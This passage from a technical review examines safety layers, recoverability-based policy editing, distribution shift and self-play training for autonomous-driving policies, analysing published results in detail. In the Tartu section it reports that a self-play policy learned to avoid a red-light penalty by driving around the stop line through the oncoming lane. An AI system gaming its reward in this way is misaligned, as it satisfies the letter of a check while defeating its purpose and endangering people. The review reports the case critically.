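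Traffic that reacts can also be unrealistic. In nuPlan's reactive mode, the other vehicles follow the middle of their lane and adjust their speed to whatever is ahead, while pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements. *CaRL* (2025) reports that the recorded human path scores 93.5 out of 100 in replay but only 80.3 among these rule-based cars. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), which uses other test scenes, the human path scores 75.9 with the rule-based cars and 94.3 with cars whose behaviour a network has learned from data. The human path is the same within each comparison, so much of the lower score must come from the unrealistic traffic.

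Learned traffic models don't necessarily solve this problem. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that every learned model it evaluated caused far fewer collisions than replay when the tested car departed from the recording, but the models that matched recordings best did not always react best. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their reactive vehicles behave like real drivers.

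Crash rates from either kind of test are therefore poor estimates of crash rates on the road. Comparisons between policies are more reliable. The four policies in the *AETHER* study ranked in the same order with both kinds of traffic, although the differences between policies ranked next to each other were too small to be certain.

### A lane-changing policy on German motorways

In 2020, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff reported an early test of a safety layer on replayed traffic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*. They used 5.1 hours of highD, the motorway recordings on which Geiger and Straehle later tested their imitator, and cut them into scenes of about 12.5 seconds. In each scene, the policy replaced one car and had to reach that car's final position before the recording ended.

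The policy could change to the left or right lane or stay in its own. It received the distances and relative speeds of up to six vehicles within 150 metres, and the car's own speed, acceleration and distance from the goal. The safety layer computed reachable sets for the other vehicles and masked every manoeuvre it could not verify. If no manoeuvre was left, a verified cruise control kept the car in its lane at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

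Krasowski and colleagues trained four policies, using two kinds of network, each with and without the layer. Unlike the plain network, the recurrent network can use information from earlier moments, such as whether a nearby car has been speeding up. The researchers then tested each policy with and without the layer, leaving out scenes in which another vehicle caused a crash.

| Training | Network | Crashed, no layer in test | Reached goal, no layer in test | Crashed, layer in test | Reached goal, layer in test |
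|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without layer | Recurrent | 1.3% | 95.0% | 0% | 87% |
| Without layer | Plain | 0.8% | 97.1% | 0% | 87% |
| With layer | Recurrent | 23% | about 70% | 0% | 87.5% |
| With layer | Plain | 27% | about 35% | 0% | 75.4% |

The policies trained with the layer also caused no crashes during training. In the usual comparison, policies that always had the layer crashed in 0% of scenes, and policies that never had it crashed in about 1%. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems because the test set was probably small. The published percentages fit a set of about 240 scenes, in which one unprotected policy would have crashed twice and the other three times. No crashes in 240 scenes is compatible with a true crash rate of up to 1.25%.

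Policies that always had the layer also reached the goal less often, in 75 to 88% of scenes compared with 95 to 97% for policies that never had it. The policies with the layer drove at almost the same average speed as the human drivers, so it did not slow them down in general. Krasowski and colleagues explain that in dense traffic the reachable sets leave little free space. The recorded drivers sometimes kept less than the safe distance, which the layer never allowed.

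These success rates are modest for such an easy task. The human drivers changed lanes in only about one in ten scenes, so a car that stayed in its lane and kept pace with traffic could have reached the goal in roughly 90% of them.

Training with the layer needed a million steps instead of three million, because the policy spent no steps on dangerous manoeuvres. But each step took 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112, 49 times as long, because the layer had to plan and check every available manoeuvre, not just the chosen one. Overall, training took 16 times as much computing time. Krasowski and colleagues wrote that the code needed optimising before the faster learning could save computing time.

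### Removing the layer, and adding it later

When Krasowski and colleagues removed the layer from the policies that had trained with it, the policies crashed in 23% and 27% of scenes. They had no crashes with the layer, so it must have prevented dozens. This is much better evidence that the layer works than the comparison between 0% and 1%.

It also shows how little these policies had learned about safety. The reward included a penalty of 100 for a crash and a second penalty that grew as the gap to another vehicle shrank. With the layer in place, neither situation occurred, so the policies never incurred the penalties. Training also did not discourage them from proposing dangerous manoeuvres, which the layer masked.

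When Krasowski and colleagues added the layer to policies trained without it, the policies had no crashes and reached the goal in 87% of scenes. Of the two policies trained with the layer, one matched that rate and the other was about 12 percentage points lower. Training with the layer therefore brought no benefit in the final test. Each combination had only one trained policy, so the 12-point gap may partly reflect an unlucky training run.

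### Why theory favours training with the layer

This result appears to conflict with Geiger and Straehle's theorem, in which the imitation error can grow with the square of the driving time if the layer is added only after training, but grows linearly if training includes it. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) later proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that training with a perfect layer does not reduce performance in the long run, which also favours including the layer in training.

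A perfect layer in their sense leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. The proof treats the layer as part of the environment. The learner may propose any action, and the reward and next state depend on the action the layer outputs. The layer doesn't alter safe proposals, so every safe way of driving remains available, and it blocks all unsafe ones. The best policy behind the layer therefore earns exactly as much reward as the best safe policy, so a learner within ε of one is also within ε of the other.

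The theorem assumes that the rules of the environment don't change over time, that rewards are bounded, that every drive starts in a state from which safety is possible, and that the learning algorithm converges. Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with a simulated wheeled robot among fixed obstacles. A layer simulated each action and its fallback in advance. With this layer, the robot had no safety violations in training and earned at least as much reward as unprotected learners. Stopping was always safe for this robot, which made the fallback easy to verify.

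Neither theorem contradicts the motorway result. Oh and colleagues proved that training with a perfect layer loses nothing, but they did not prove that adding the layer after training must lose something. The motorway layer was also far from perfect, because it rejected many safe manoeuvres. Geiger and Straehle's quadratic error applies to the worst environments, and their test on the same recordings also found almost no difference between the two ways of training. On a motorway, a car whose lane change the layer rejects stays in its lane, where it has spent most of its training.

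The difference should be larger if the layer intervenes all the time. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested this with a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight slightly larger than the permitted area, so a drone that followed it closely kept running into the limits. The table gives the average score out of a maximum of 250.

| Training | Tested with layer | Tested without layer |
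|---|---|---|
| No layer, no safety penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No layer, best penalty for violations | 210 | 222 |
| Layer, weak penalty for needing correction | 213 | 11 |
| Layer, medium penalty | 214 | 31 |
| Layer, strong penalty | 211 | 211 |

When the layer was active during testing, the best policy trained with it scored 7% higher than the plain policy trained without it, but only 2% higher than the best policy trained without it. These gains are small compared with the spread of about 14 points within each group. Removing the layer reduced performance drastically unless training had included a strong penalty for needing correction. Even with that penalty, the drone broke its safety limits without the layer.

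*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) argues that using the same layer in training and deployment is critical, because the policy learns to work with it and avoid needless corrections. The swap tests suggest that such a policy can also become dependent on the layer. A team that trains on real roads has to accept that risk, because it needs protection from the start, and it should keep the layer permanently. For motorway policies trained in a simulator, adding the layer after training still looks reasonable.

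### Correcting a policy only where it would fail

Guan and Li (November 2026) also begin with a finished policy in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*. They look for the states where this particular policy would eventually crash but a correction can still prevent the crash, rather than checking every action. Their method leaves the policy unchanged in all other states.

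The policy's *feasible set* consists of the states from which it stays safe forever without help. The *recoverable set* consists of the states outside the feasible set from which some sequence of corrections leads safely back into it.

For example, suppose a policy never brakes harder than 3 m/s², although the car can brake at 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, the policy needs 67 metres to stop. If a stationary lorry is 80 metres ahead, the state is in the feasible set. If the lorry is 40 metres ahead, the policy would crash, but the state is recoverable because one second of full braking slows the car to 12 m/s over 16 metres, and the policy can just stop in the remaining 24 metres. If the lorry is 20 metres ahead, even full braking can't prevent the crash, so the state is in neither set unless the car can swerve.

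The feasible set depends on the policy, unlike the safe action set, which depends only on what the vehicle can do. Some states are in neither of Guan and Li's sets even though a different policy could keep driving safely from them forever. Their example is a car that can stay safe on a slip road but can't get back to the lane the original policy can drive in.

To find the feasible set, the method starts with all currently safe states. It then repeatedly removes every state from which the policy's next action leads out of the remaining set. After *k* rounds, the set contains the states from which the policy stays safe for at least *k* steps. The feasible set consists of the states that are never removed.

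A second function, *G*, measures how quickly the car can recover. It is 1 in the feasible set and 0 in unsafe states. Everywhere else,

*G*(*s*) = β · max over actions *a* of *G*(next state after *a*)

where β is a number slightly below 1. If the fastest safe recovery takes *n* steps, *G* equals βⁿ, and if recovery is impossible, it equals 0. With β = 0.99 and steps of a tenth of a second, the car 40 metres from the lorry needs ten steps, so *G* is about 0.90. Repeated calculation always converges to the right values, because each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor β.

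The action of the edited policy is

π(*s*) + *g*(*s*) · δ(*s*)

where π is the original policy, δ is a learned correction and *g* is a gate that is either 0 or 1. The gate opens when the car enters the recoverable set and closes when it is back in the feasible set. While the gate is closed, the edited policy behaves exactly like the original, whose weights never change.

### What the theorem guarantees

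Guan and Li prove that the edited policy never enters an unsafe state, provided that every disturbance leaves the car in either the feasible or the recoverable set. This holds because the original policy is safe by definition in the feasible set, and the correction follows an existing safe path back from the recoverable set. They also prove that the best correction returns the car to the feasible set as quickly as possible.

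The guarantee applies during deployment to the policy and its correction together. It assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Real traffic isn't deterministic, because one driver may brake where another accelerates. In the theorem, such differences are disturbances, and the guarantee covers them only if the car can still recover. No method can guarantee safety after a disturbance that makes a crash unavoidable.

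In a replay, however, other road users do the same thing every time, so replay meets the theorem's assumption about traffic much better than a real road does.

### Networks in place of exact sets

Nobody can compute these sets exactly for city traffic, so Guan and Li train two networks to estimate them. They train the feasibility network, *F*, on simulated drives of the original policy. If a drive ends without a collision or leaving the drivable area, they label every state in it 1. If the drive fails, they label every state up to the failure 0. The drives have a limited length, so the last state of a successful drive counts as feasible even if the policy would have crashed a second later.

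The network for *G* learns from attempts to recover, and reinforcement learning (PPO) trains the correction to raise *G*. The correction shifts points in the first two seconds of the policy's planned path and fades out before the three-second mark.

In the theory, the gate opens if *F* = 0 and *G* > 0. In practice, it opens if the estimate of *F* is below 0.3 and that of *G* is at least 0.1, and it closes once the estimate of *F* exceeds 0.9. The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 stops the gate from rapidly opening and closing. The threshold for *G* is low. Since the network learns from attempts that may fail, an estimate of 0.1 could mean that a quick recovery succeeds only about one time in ten.

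Guan and Li first tried the method on a simple road with a slip road and construction work, where the car controls only its sideways speed. They could compute the true sets for this two-dimensional problem and check the learned recoverable set against the true one, which is not possible for city traffic. The learned set grew during training until it reached the true one.

### One repaired scene

A nuPlan scene that was not in the training data illustrates the correction. The car approaches a red light while another vehicle comes from the side and stops to let it pass. Under the original policy, the car keeps slowing for the light. The other vehicle starts moving again at 11.3 seconds, and the two collide at 14.1 seconds.

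With the edited policy, the gate opened three times, for a total of 2.1 seconds, and the car sped up and got past. When Guan and Li switched off either of the first two corrections, the car crashed. Without the third, the smallest gap between the vehicles shrank from 53 to 45 centimetres.

The other vehicle in this scene was replayed from a recording. A real driver who had stopped to let a car pass might well have waited longer for a slow one, so the original crash may be partly an artefact of the replay. The repair also makes the car drive faster towards an intersection with a red light. The training labels count only collisions and leaving the drivable area as failures, so running the light would not count as one.

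### Results on 1,708 scenes

The main test used 1,708 nuPlan scenes, many of them rare or hazardous. The original policy crashed or left the drivable area in 244 of them. For comparison, Guan and Li also retrained all the original policy's weights with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same unsafe training scenes.

| | Original policy | Edited policy | Retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
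| Repaired, of 244 unsafe scenes | – | 117 (48.0%) | 111 (45.5%) |
| Still safe, of 1,464 safe scenes | 1,464 | 1,451 (99.1%) | 871 (59.5%) |
| Unsafe scenes in total | 244 | 140 | 726 |

The paper's abstract reports a 48% reduction in safety incidents, but this figure includes only the scenes that the edit repaired. The edited policy also failed in 13 scenes that the original had handled safely, so the number of unsafe scenes fell by 43%, from 244 to 140.

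Retraining repaired almost as many scenes but broke 593 others, so the retrained policy failed about three times as often as the original. This shows how much a policy can forget when it is trained only on its failures. The retrained policy is also a weak baseline. Guan and Li mention several common ways to limit forgetting, such as penalising large departures from the original policy, but the policy in their results was retrained conventionally. Training it on safe scenes as well would probably have preserved more of its skill.

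In the scenes that were already safe, the edited policy's average driving scores, including comfort and efficiency, changed by less than half a point. The gate opened in 5.8% of these scenes, or about 85. When the gate is closed, the edited policy drives exactly like the original, so the 13 new failures almost certainly came from those 85 scenes. If so, roughly one in seven scenes with an unnecessary correction ended in a failure.

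### How a proof can go with a 48% repair rate

With exact sets and the best possible correction, the edited policy would rescue the car from every recoverable state and never interfere in the feasible set. The 48% result is consistent with this, because the test used estimated sets and a learned correction, and some of the scenes may have been impossible to repair.

The gate opened in 83% of the unsafe scenes, or about 202. In the other 42 or so, either the feasibility network failed to detect the danger or the other network classified the state as unrecoverable. In about 85 of the scenes where the gate opened, the car still failed. The correction may have come too late or been too weak, or the state may never have been recoverable. These explanations can't be separated without the true recoverable set, so the repair rate measures how well the networks and the correction worked together and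 doesn't test the theorem.

The 13 new failures are more informative, because at least one of the learned parts must have been wrong in these scenes, unless the simulated car met a disturbance it could not recover from. In a scene that the original policy finished safely, an exact gate would open only if that policy was going to crash after the recording ended, and the best correction would then have been safe too.

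Guan and Li's networks can be wrong in either direction, unlike the inner approximation in Wang and Althoff's safety layer. If *F* is too high in a dangerous state, the gate stays closed and the original policy keeps driving towards a crash. The proof would apply again, over a smaller range of states, if the networks never accepted a state outside the true sets and the correction always led back safely, but training on a limited number of simulated drives can't ensure that.

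## Tests on traffic unlike the training traffic

A policy that drives well in one set of recordings may fail in another city, among drivers with different habits, or with a dirty sensor. Delavari and colleagues list transfer from simulation to reality, safety guarantees and the limited variety of simulated behaviour among the persistent problems of reinforcement learning in CARLA. The three are connected because a guarantee depends on assumptions about traffic, which engineers choose with particular traffic in mind.

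### Four meanings of "unseen"

The mildest kind of unseen traffic is new scenes from the same source, such as the 50 held-out MetaDrive scenes in the EGPO tests. A different dataset or city changes more, including junction shapes, traffic density and local driving habits. Road users can also behave in unfamiliar ways on a familiar road. Finally, the traffic may be ordinary, but the car's measurements of it may be wrong or late.

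A policy's good results in one kind of unseen traffic are weak evidence of how it will do in other kinds. For example, it can handle a new road layout and still crash when the car ahead brakes later than any simulated driver did.

### Three ways to lose a guarantee

The simplest failure occurs when a driver exceeds a bound that the safety proof assumes. For example, a reachability check that assumes drivers exceed the speed limit by at most 20% doesn't cover one who exceeds it by 50%. But a worst-case proof has a great strength under distribution shift, because it depends on which events can happen and not on how often they do. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) requires its safety model to contain every possible transition, even one with a probability of zero. A proof whose model includes drivers who run red lights still holds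 in a city where ten times as many do so, though a single such driver is enough to break it if the model leaves them out.

Layers based on probabilities lose their guarantee more easily. Suppose an action is dangerous only if the other driver ignores a give-way sign, and the model assumes that one driver in 20,000 does. The action passes the 0.9999 threshold that Bouton and colleagues used. In a city where one driver in 1,000 ignores the sign, the same action is 20 times as risky but still passes, because the layer still uses the model's rate.

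A learned safe set can also be wrong where its training data were sparse, and new traffic can make such errors common. If a safety critic misjudges a situation that made up 0.01% of its training data but makes up 1% of the traffic in a new city, the same critic will make that error 100 times as often there.

The third failure comes from the interventions. A safety layer may keep the car safe but take it to states in which the policy has never driven, like the side strip in Geiger and Straehle's example. New traffic triggers more interventions, so the car reaches such states more often. The safety proof can still hold, but the car may hesitate or get stuck.

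Jin and colleagues address this problem by running simulations before choosing an action. When the layer can't verify the policy's planned actions for the next few steps, the algorithm copies the policy's estimates of future reward and simulates driving from the current state with the layer switched on. It updates the copy from these simulated steps and uses it to choose the next action. The layer checks that action too, so an error in the simulation can cause delay but doesn't compromise safety. In small grid worlds, the method handled changes such as a moved obstacle without further training. However, the argument that the copied estimates become optimal assumes a static environment, and traffic isn't static. The safety proof also assumes a working fallback controller.

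### Training on one dataset and driving in another

In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) tested transfer between two datasets of real traffic, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan. They used 5,000 scenes from each for training and 1,000 for testing. The nuPlan scenes all came from Boston. They recreated the scenes in the MetaDrive simulator with reactive background vehicles.

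The method adds a network that estimates how many steps remain before the car next crashes or leaves the road. The algorithm labels the training data after each drive, so if the car left the road at step 80, the state at step 50 gets the label "30 steps". The network divides the next 60 steps into two-step intervals and outputs the probability that the car will next crash or leave the road in each one. The policy receives these 30 probabilities, called a *predictive safety representation*, along with its usual observations.

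This warning doesn't block any actions, so it offers no guarantee. The policy still learns through constrained reinforcement learning and can ignore the extra input. Keswani and Bhattacharyya combined the warning with five constrained reinforcement learning algorithms, including Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. The table shows averages over the five algorithms, calculated from the paper's results. Each crash or departure from the road has a cost of 2.

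| Trained on → tested on | Success without warning | Success with warning | Cost without warning | Cost with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo → Waymo | 81% | 88% | 1.95 | 1.43 |
| nuPlan → nuPlan | 75% | 75% | 2.42 | 2.78 |
| nuPlan → Waymo | 71% | 73% | 3.68 | 3.20 |
| Waymo → nuPlan | 70% | 66% | 4.08 | 2.41 |

The warning clearly helped on familiar Waymo traffic, where it raised the success rate of one algorithm, penalized PPO, from 89% to 93% and lowered its cost from 1.96 to 1.25. Penalized PPO also improved on both measures on nuPlan, but the warning more than doubled another algorithm's cost there, from 2.49 to 5.17.

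The evidence that the warning helps with transfer is mixed. Across the ten transfer comparisons, success rose in five and cost fell in six, but both improved in only two. The best case was CPO trained on Waymo and tested on nuPlan, where success rose from 79% to 83% and cost fell from 2.13 to 0.86. That policy also beat the version trained on nuPlan. Penalized PPO, also trained on Waymo and tested on nuPlan, dropped from 75% to 56% success. Much of the fall in average cost in the last row comes from one algorithm that had done extremely badly without the warning.

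The choice of training data seems to matter more. On Waymo scenes, policies trained on nuPlan had about twice the cost of policies trained on Waymo. On nuPlan scenes, policies trained on Waymo had only about a quarter more cost than policies trained on nuPlan. Keswani and Bhattacharyya attribute this difference to the greater variety of the Waymo scenes, which have more junctions and an average of 85 vehicles, compared with 52 in nuPlan. That is plausible, but the evidence is a single comparison between two datasets.

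None of these policies is close to safe. Replaying the human driver's path gave a cost of 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on nuPlan. The lowest cost of any policy trained and tested on the same dataset was 1.15 on both, about 7 times the replay cost on Waymo and 16 times on nuPlan.

### Effect sizes that look too large

Keswani and Bhattacharyya report effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.86 for success and 0.70 to 0.83 for cost, on a scale where 0.5 already counts as large. They define the effect size as

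*r* = |*z*|/√*n*

where *z* is the test statistic and *n* is the sample size, here 1,000 scenes. Success is a yes or no for each scene. If *b* scenes change from failure to success and *c* change the other way, *z* is at most (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*).

For PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, success on Waymo rose from 81% to 90%, so *b* − *c* is 90. Even if no scene had got worse, *z* would be √90, or about 9.5, and *r* would be 0.30. The paper reports 0.85, which would fit if *n* counted only the scenes whose outcome changed, for example 98 gained and 8 lost. In that case *r* would measure how one-sided the changes were rather than how large, and a policy that gained one scene and lost none would get an *r* of 1.

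The significance tests treat only the choice of scenes as random, so they show that these particular trained networks differ, not that another training run would give the same result. Some of the significant differences are declines.

### Noisy measurements

In the same study, Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random errors to the simulated laser distances and tested each noise level on 500 Waymo scenes. The average cost of plain CPO rose from about 2 to more than 10 even at fairly low noise. With the warning, the cost stayed below 3. The warning comes from the same noisy measurements, so it adds no information, but it seems to steady the policy, whose actions varied much less with noise when the warning was included.

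This is the study's most convincing result, though it covers only one kind of fault. The errors were independent for each of the 120 laser beams, so a network can average many of them out. Rain, glare or a blocked sensor affects neighbouring measurements together, and averaging can't recover a cyclist that every beam missed. Keswani and Bhattacharyya call for tests with more realistic faults. The extra network takes 52 milliseconds per prediction. They consider this minimal, but it would use up about half of a 0.1-second control step.

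### Measurements that arrive late

An accurate measurement can still mislead a safety layer if it arrives late, because the traffic has since moved. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends safety layers to delayed measurements and keeps a worst-case guarantee. The layer has an old state and a record of the car's own actions since then, but it has no record of what other road users did, so it accounts for everything they could have done.

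Suppose the delay is 1.5 seconds and another car was last observed at 10 m/s. The model lets cars speed up or slow down by up to 2 m/s², so the other car could now be travelling at anything from 7 to 13 m/s. It could also be up to 2.25 metres ahead of or behind where it would be at constant speed.

The algorithm computes the permitted actions before the drive, starting with no delay and adding one step at a time. With a delay of three steps, it permits an action only if the rest of the plan would be permitted with a delay of two, whichever observation arrives next. The computation grows quickly with the delay because the layer must store a separate answer for each sequence of recent actions. If the car has three actions to choose from, there are 27 sequences for a delay of three steps and 59,049 for a delay of ten.

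Cano Córdoba tested the layer in CARLA with a deliberately reckless driver, at a junction with another car and at a pedestrian crossing. For the junction, computing the layer took 1.5 seconds with no delay and 167 seconds with a delay of three half-second steps. The car had no collisions in any of the tests, and with longer delays the layer intervened earlier and for longer. The thesis doesn't give the number of runs, so we can't calculate a bound on the crash rate from this result.

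A separate grid-world test measured the loss in performance. A robot had to collect treasures while avoiding a child who chased it. With a three-step delay, the robot's score fell from 50 to 30 and interventions rose from 117 to 182 per 2,000 steps.

The guarantee covers any delay up to the chosen maximum, but only for behaviour the model allows. The model lets a pedestrian move one metre per half-second, so after 1.5 seconds the layer allows for three metres, while a child running at 4 m/s would have covered six. Cano Córdoba acknowledges that the layer's response is undefined when real behaviour falls outside the model. In some CARLA runs, the car reached states with no permitted action because the model rounds positions and speeds. The proof no longer applied in those states, though no crash followed.

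### What conformal prediction promises

Instead of assuming worst-case limits on other drivers' behavior, statistical guarantees assume that test traffic comes from the same distribution as the data used to derive the guarantee, an assumption that fails under distribution shift.

Suppose a network predicts where a nearby car will be one second later. For conformal prediction, engineers collect *n* calibration cases that the network hasn't trained on and sort the prediction errors from smallest to largest. If they accept an error rate of α, they use the error at position

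*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

as the bound. The new case must be *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, which means that every order of the *n* + 1 cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank among them, so it stays within the bound with probability at least 1 − α.

For α = 0.001, *n* must be at least 999 for the list to include position *k*. With exactly 999 cases, the bound is the largest error among them.

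The 999 cases should come from separate scenes, because consecutive moments from one drive are too similar to represent a new drive. An error rate of 0.001 is high for a car. At ten predictions a second, the prediction error would exceed the bound about once every 100 seconds for each nearby vehicle.

The guaranteed failure rate is also an average over all cases. If cyclists make up 1% of cases, the bound could fail for one cyclist in ten and for nobody else, and the overall rate would still be 0.001. The 2025 racing-car study reduced this problem by calculating a separate bound for each region of the state space, but each region then needs enough of its own calibration cases.

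If the car moves to another city where 1% of cases are of a kind missing from the calibration data, and the network is badly wrong in all of them, the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. The car can also cause a shift itself. Once it plans with the new bounds, it drives differently and other drivers respond, so the old calibration cases no longer match the traffic it meets.

### Bounds that adapt, and bounds for whole policies

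Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the bound during use. After each prediction, it updates the working error rate:

α_new = α_old + η · (α − *m*)

Here *m* is 1 if the error exceeded the bound (a miss) and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. Each miss lowers the working rate, which widens the bound, and each success narrows the bound slightly. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches α no matter how the traffic changes.

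The step size η is a compromise. With a target of 1% and η = 0.05, a single miss can push the working rate below zero. The bound is then infinite, and the car would have to treat every position as possibly occupied for about 80 predictions. With η = 0.005, one miss doesn't make the bound infinite, but the proof guarantees an average miss rate within one percentage point of the target only after about 20,000 predictions, or 33 minutes at ten predictions a second. With either step size, the method adjusts only after a miss, which on a road may already have caused a crash.

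*PAC-Bayes bounds* apply to a whole policy rather than single predictions. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) They cover a policy drawn at random from a distribution that training has adjusted. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average failure rate in new environments is at most

failure rate in training + √((*D* + ln(2√*N*/δ))/(2*N*))

*N* is the number of training environments, and *D* measures how far training moved the distribution from one the engineers fixed beforehand. For *N* = 1,000, *D* = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound adds 9.3 percentage points to the failure rate in training. With 100,000 environments, it adds about one point. A *D* of 10 is optimistic for a large network.

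A tighter version of the formula bounds the failure rate at 1.7% after 1,000 environments without a failure. The 3/*n* rule would give 0.3% for 1,000 separate test scenes without a failure. PAC-Bayes, however, allows every scene to be used for training. Its bound requires new environments to come from the same distribution as the training ones, so it covers new scenes from the same source but not other kinds of unseen traffic.

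### Very broad experience instead of constraints

Another way to prepare a policy for unfamiliar traffic is to train it on as wide a range of traffic as possible. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving without any human data. In *self-play*, copies of the same policy control all the road users, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy does. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran up to 150 road users at once in each of 38,400 worlds. Training cost under $5 per million kilometres, or less than about $8,000 in total.

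Gigaflow randomises its simulated drivers because copies of one policy would soon adapt to each other. Each copy gets its own vehicle size and its own reward weights for collisions, comfort, traffic lights and other factors. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The policy receives its own weights but not those of other drivers, so it has to learn to handle behaviour it can't predict. The simulator also adds noise and hides some objects.

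The policy learns safety only through penalties in the reward, which are a soft constraint. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested it on benchmarks it had never trained on. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) took the same broad approach with a network a tenth of the size, trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The table compares Gigaflow with the best earlier systems and with one of the two Tartu policies, a Transformer. The other Tartu policy scored 30, 27 and 18 on the three CARLA benchmarks, in the table's order, and collided in 4.32% of Waymax scenes.

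| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier system | Tartu policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0, score | 93 | 90 | 29 |
| CARLA LAV routes, score | 99 | 94 | 17 |
| CARLA Longest6 routes, score | 92 | 83 | 23 |
| nuPlan Val14, score | 93.8 | 92.2 | – |
| Waymax, scenes with a collision | 0.43% | 4.59% | 2.20% |

Gigaflow's results are impressive because the earlier systems were built or trained for the particular benchmark. But a high score on a familiar benchmark may not require huge amounts of self-play. *CaRL* reached 93.1 on nuPlan with a thousandth of the samples, although it used similar computing power overall.

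Gigaflow's policy collided in 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenes, which start from Waymo's recordings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision and judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the rest, another car swerved into the policy's car or the scene began with a collision already under way. The researchers released videos of the failures, so readers can check these judgements.

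The starting positions came from recordings, but a rule-based car-following model controlled the other vehicles in both nuPlan and Waymax. The abstract therefore overstates the tests when it describes them as driving "amidst human drivers". They show that the policy can handle maps and driver models that weren't in its training, but they show less about how it handles human drivers.

### Seventeen years or twenty hours

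The best-known figure from the study is an average of 17.5 years of driving, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured this in Gigaflow itself. All 50 drivers in each world used the same trained network, set to prioritise safety. They also removed the noise in the vehicles' motion, replaced the randomised traffic lights with regular ones and made each car treat others as slightly larger than they were. For comparison, they mention that American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but those drivers share the road with people who drive in different ways and are not all careful.

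The Waymax scenes last eight seconds each and total 98 hours, so five at-fault collisions is about one every 20 hours. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the 17.5 years recorded among copies of the same driver, since the Waymax scenes include many merges, difficult turns and pedestrians, and faulty data contributed to some of the collisions. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that a driver's record among copies of itself is a poor guide to its safety in other traffic.

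### What broke in the Tartu policy

The Tartu policy's low CARLA scores don't refute the approach. Its Transformer was trained on 57 years of simulated experience, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow, and had never driven on CARLA's maps. It avoided collisions with other vehicles and pedestrians about as well as Gigaflow's policy did, and lost points mostly on traffic rules and navigation.

Some of those failures show that a policy can satisfy one simulator's definition of safe driving and break another's. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations. In about 16% of them, the policy drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane. The training simulator penalised crossing this line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy had learned to go around it. Most of the other violations arose because CARLA records one if a car is still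 entering the junction when the light changes.

At pedestrian crossings in Tartu, the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, it drove across in front of them in 15% of scenes. There were no collisions in 63 test encounters at junctions, but hiding the give-way lines changed the policy's behaviour in only one of them. The policy had learned to avoid other cars without learning who has priority. That works when every car runs the same policy, but a human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait.

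Small differences in the vehicle also affected performance. The policy made no real progress in CARLA until training included random, hidden errors of up to 10% in steering and acceleration. Sisask and colleagues plan to use the policy on real roads but consider its collision rate too high. They also note that it assumes perfect detection of everything around the car.

### Drivers the policy has not met

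Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested whether self-play prepares a policy for other drivers. They trained policies with PPO for 100 billion steps and measured at-fault collisions during training. The policy soon had almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself, but it had roughly ten times as many among rule-based cars. Further training didn't steadily reduce the collisions among rule-based cars, and a more detailed reward didn't help.

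These policies lacked Gigaflow's randomised reward weights, which Distelzweig and colleagues describe as an effective remedy. The result therefore shows that a lot of experience isn't enough if it all involves one kind of driver.

A little human data may be a less demanding remedy. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained an imitator on 30 minutes of human driving. They then trained a new policy by self-play, with a penalty for actions to which the imitator gave a low probability. In 10,000 new Waymo scenes with replayed traffic, at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% with pure self-play to 0.7% with this method. With three hours of human driving, the rate was 0.6%.

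But the policy left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%, so the share of scenes it completed without either kind of failure barely changed (96.8% compared with 96.7%). The human data did make the policy more compatible with human traffic, which matters because hitting someone is usually worse than touching a kerb. Because the test used replay, it measures how well the policy fits around human driving rather than how it interacts with people.

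### Dangerous scenes on purpose

Ordinary recordings contain few dangerous moments, so a test on a random sample mostly measures routine driving. Stress tests select or create difficult scenes. CARLA can make a pedestrian run into the road when the car approaches. InterPlan, an extension of nuPlan, adds unusual situations built by hand. *TerraZero* (2026) lists construction zones, groups of crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians among the situations that Gigaflow's training left out.

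Distelzweig and colleagues searched the Waymo recordings for difficult scenes. They rated each scene by features such as crossing paths, the number of nearby vehicles and moments with less than three seconds to a collision, then kept the 1,000 with the highest ratings. They also drew 1,000 scenes at random. With rule-based traffic, a rule-based planner that had won the 2023 nuPlan competition scored 64 out of 100 on the random scenes and 24 on the difficult ones. The same planner scored 92 on the standard nuPlan test and 42 on interPlan.

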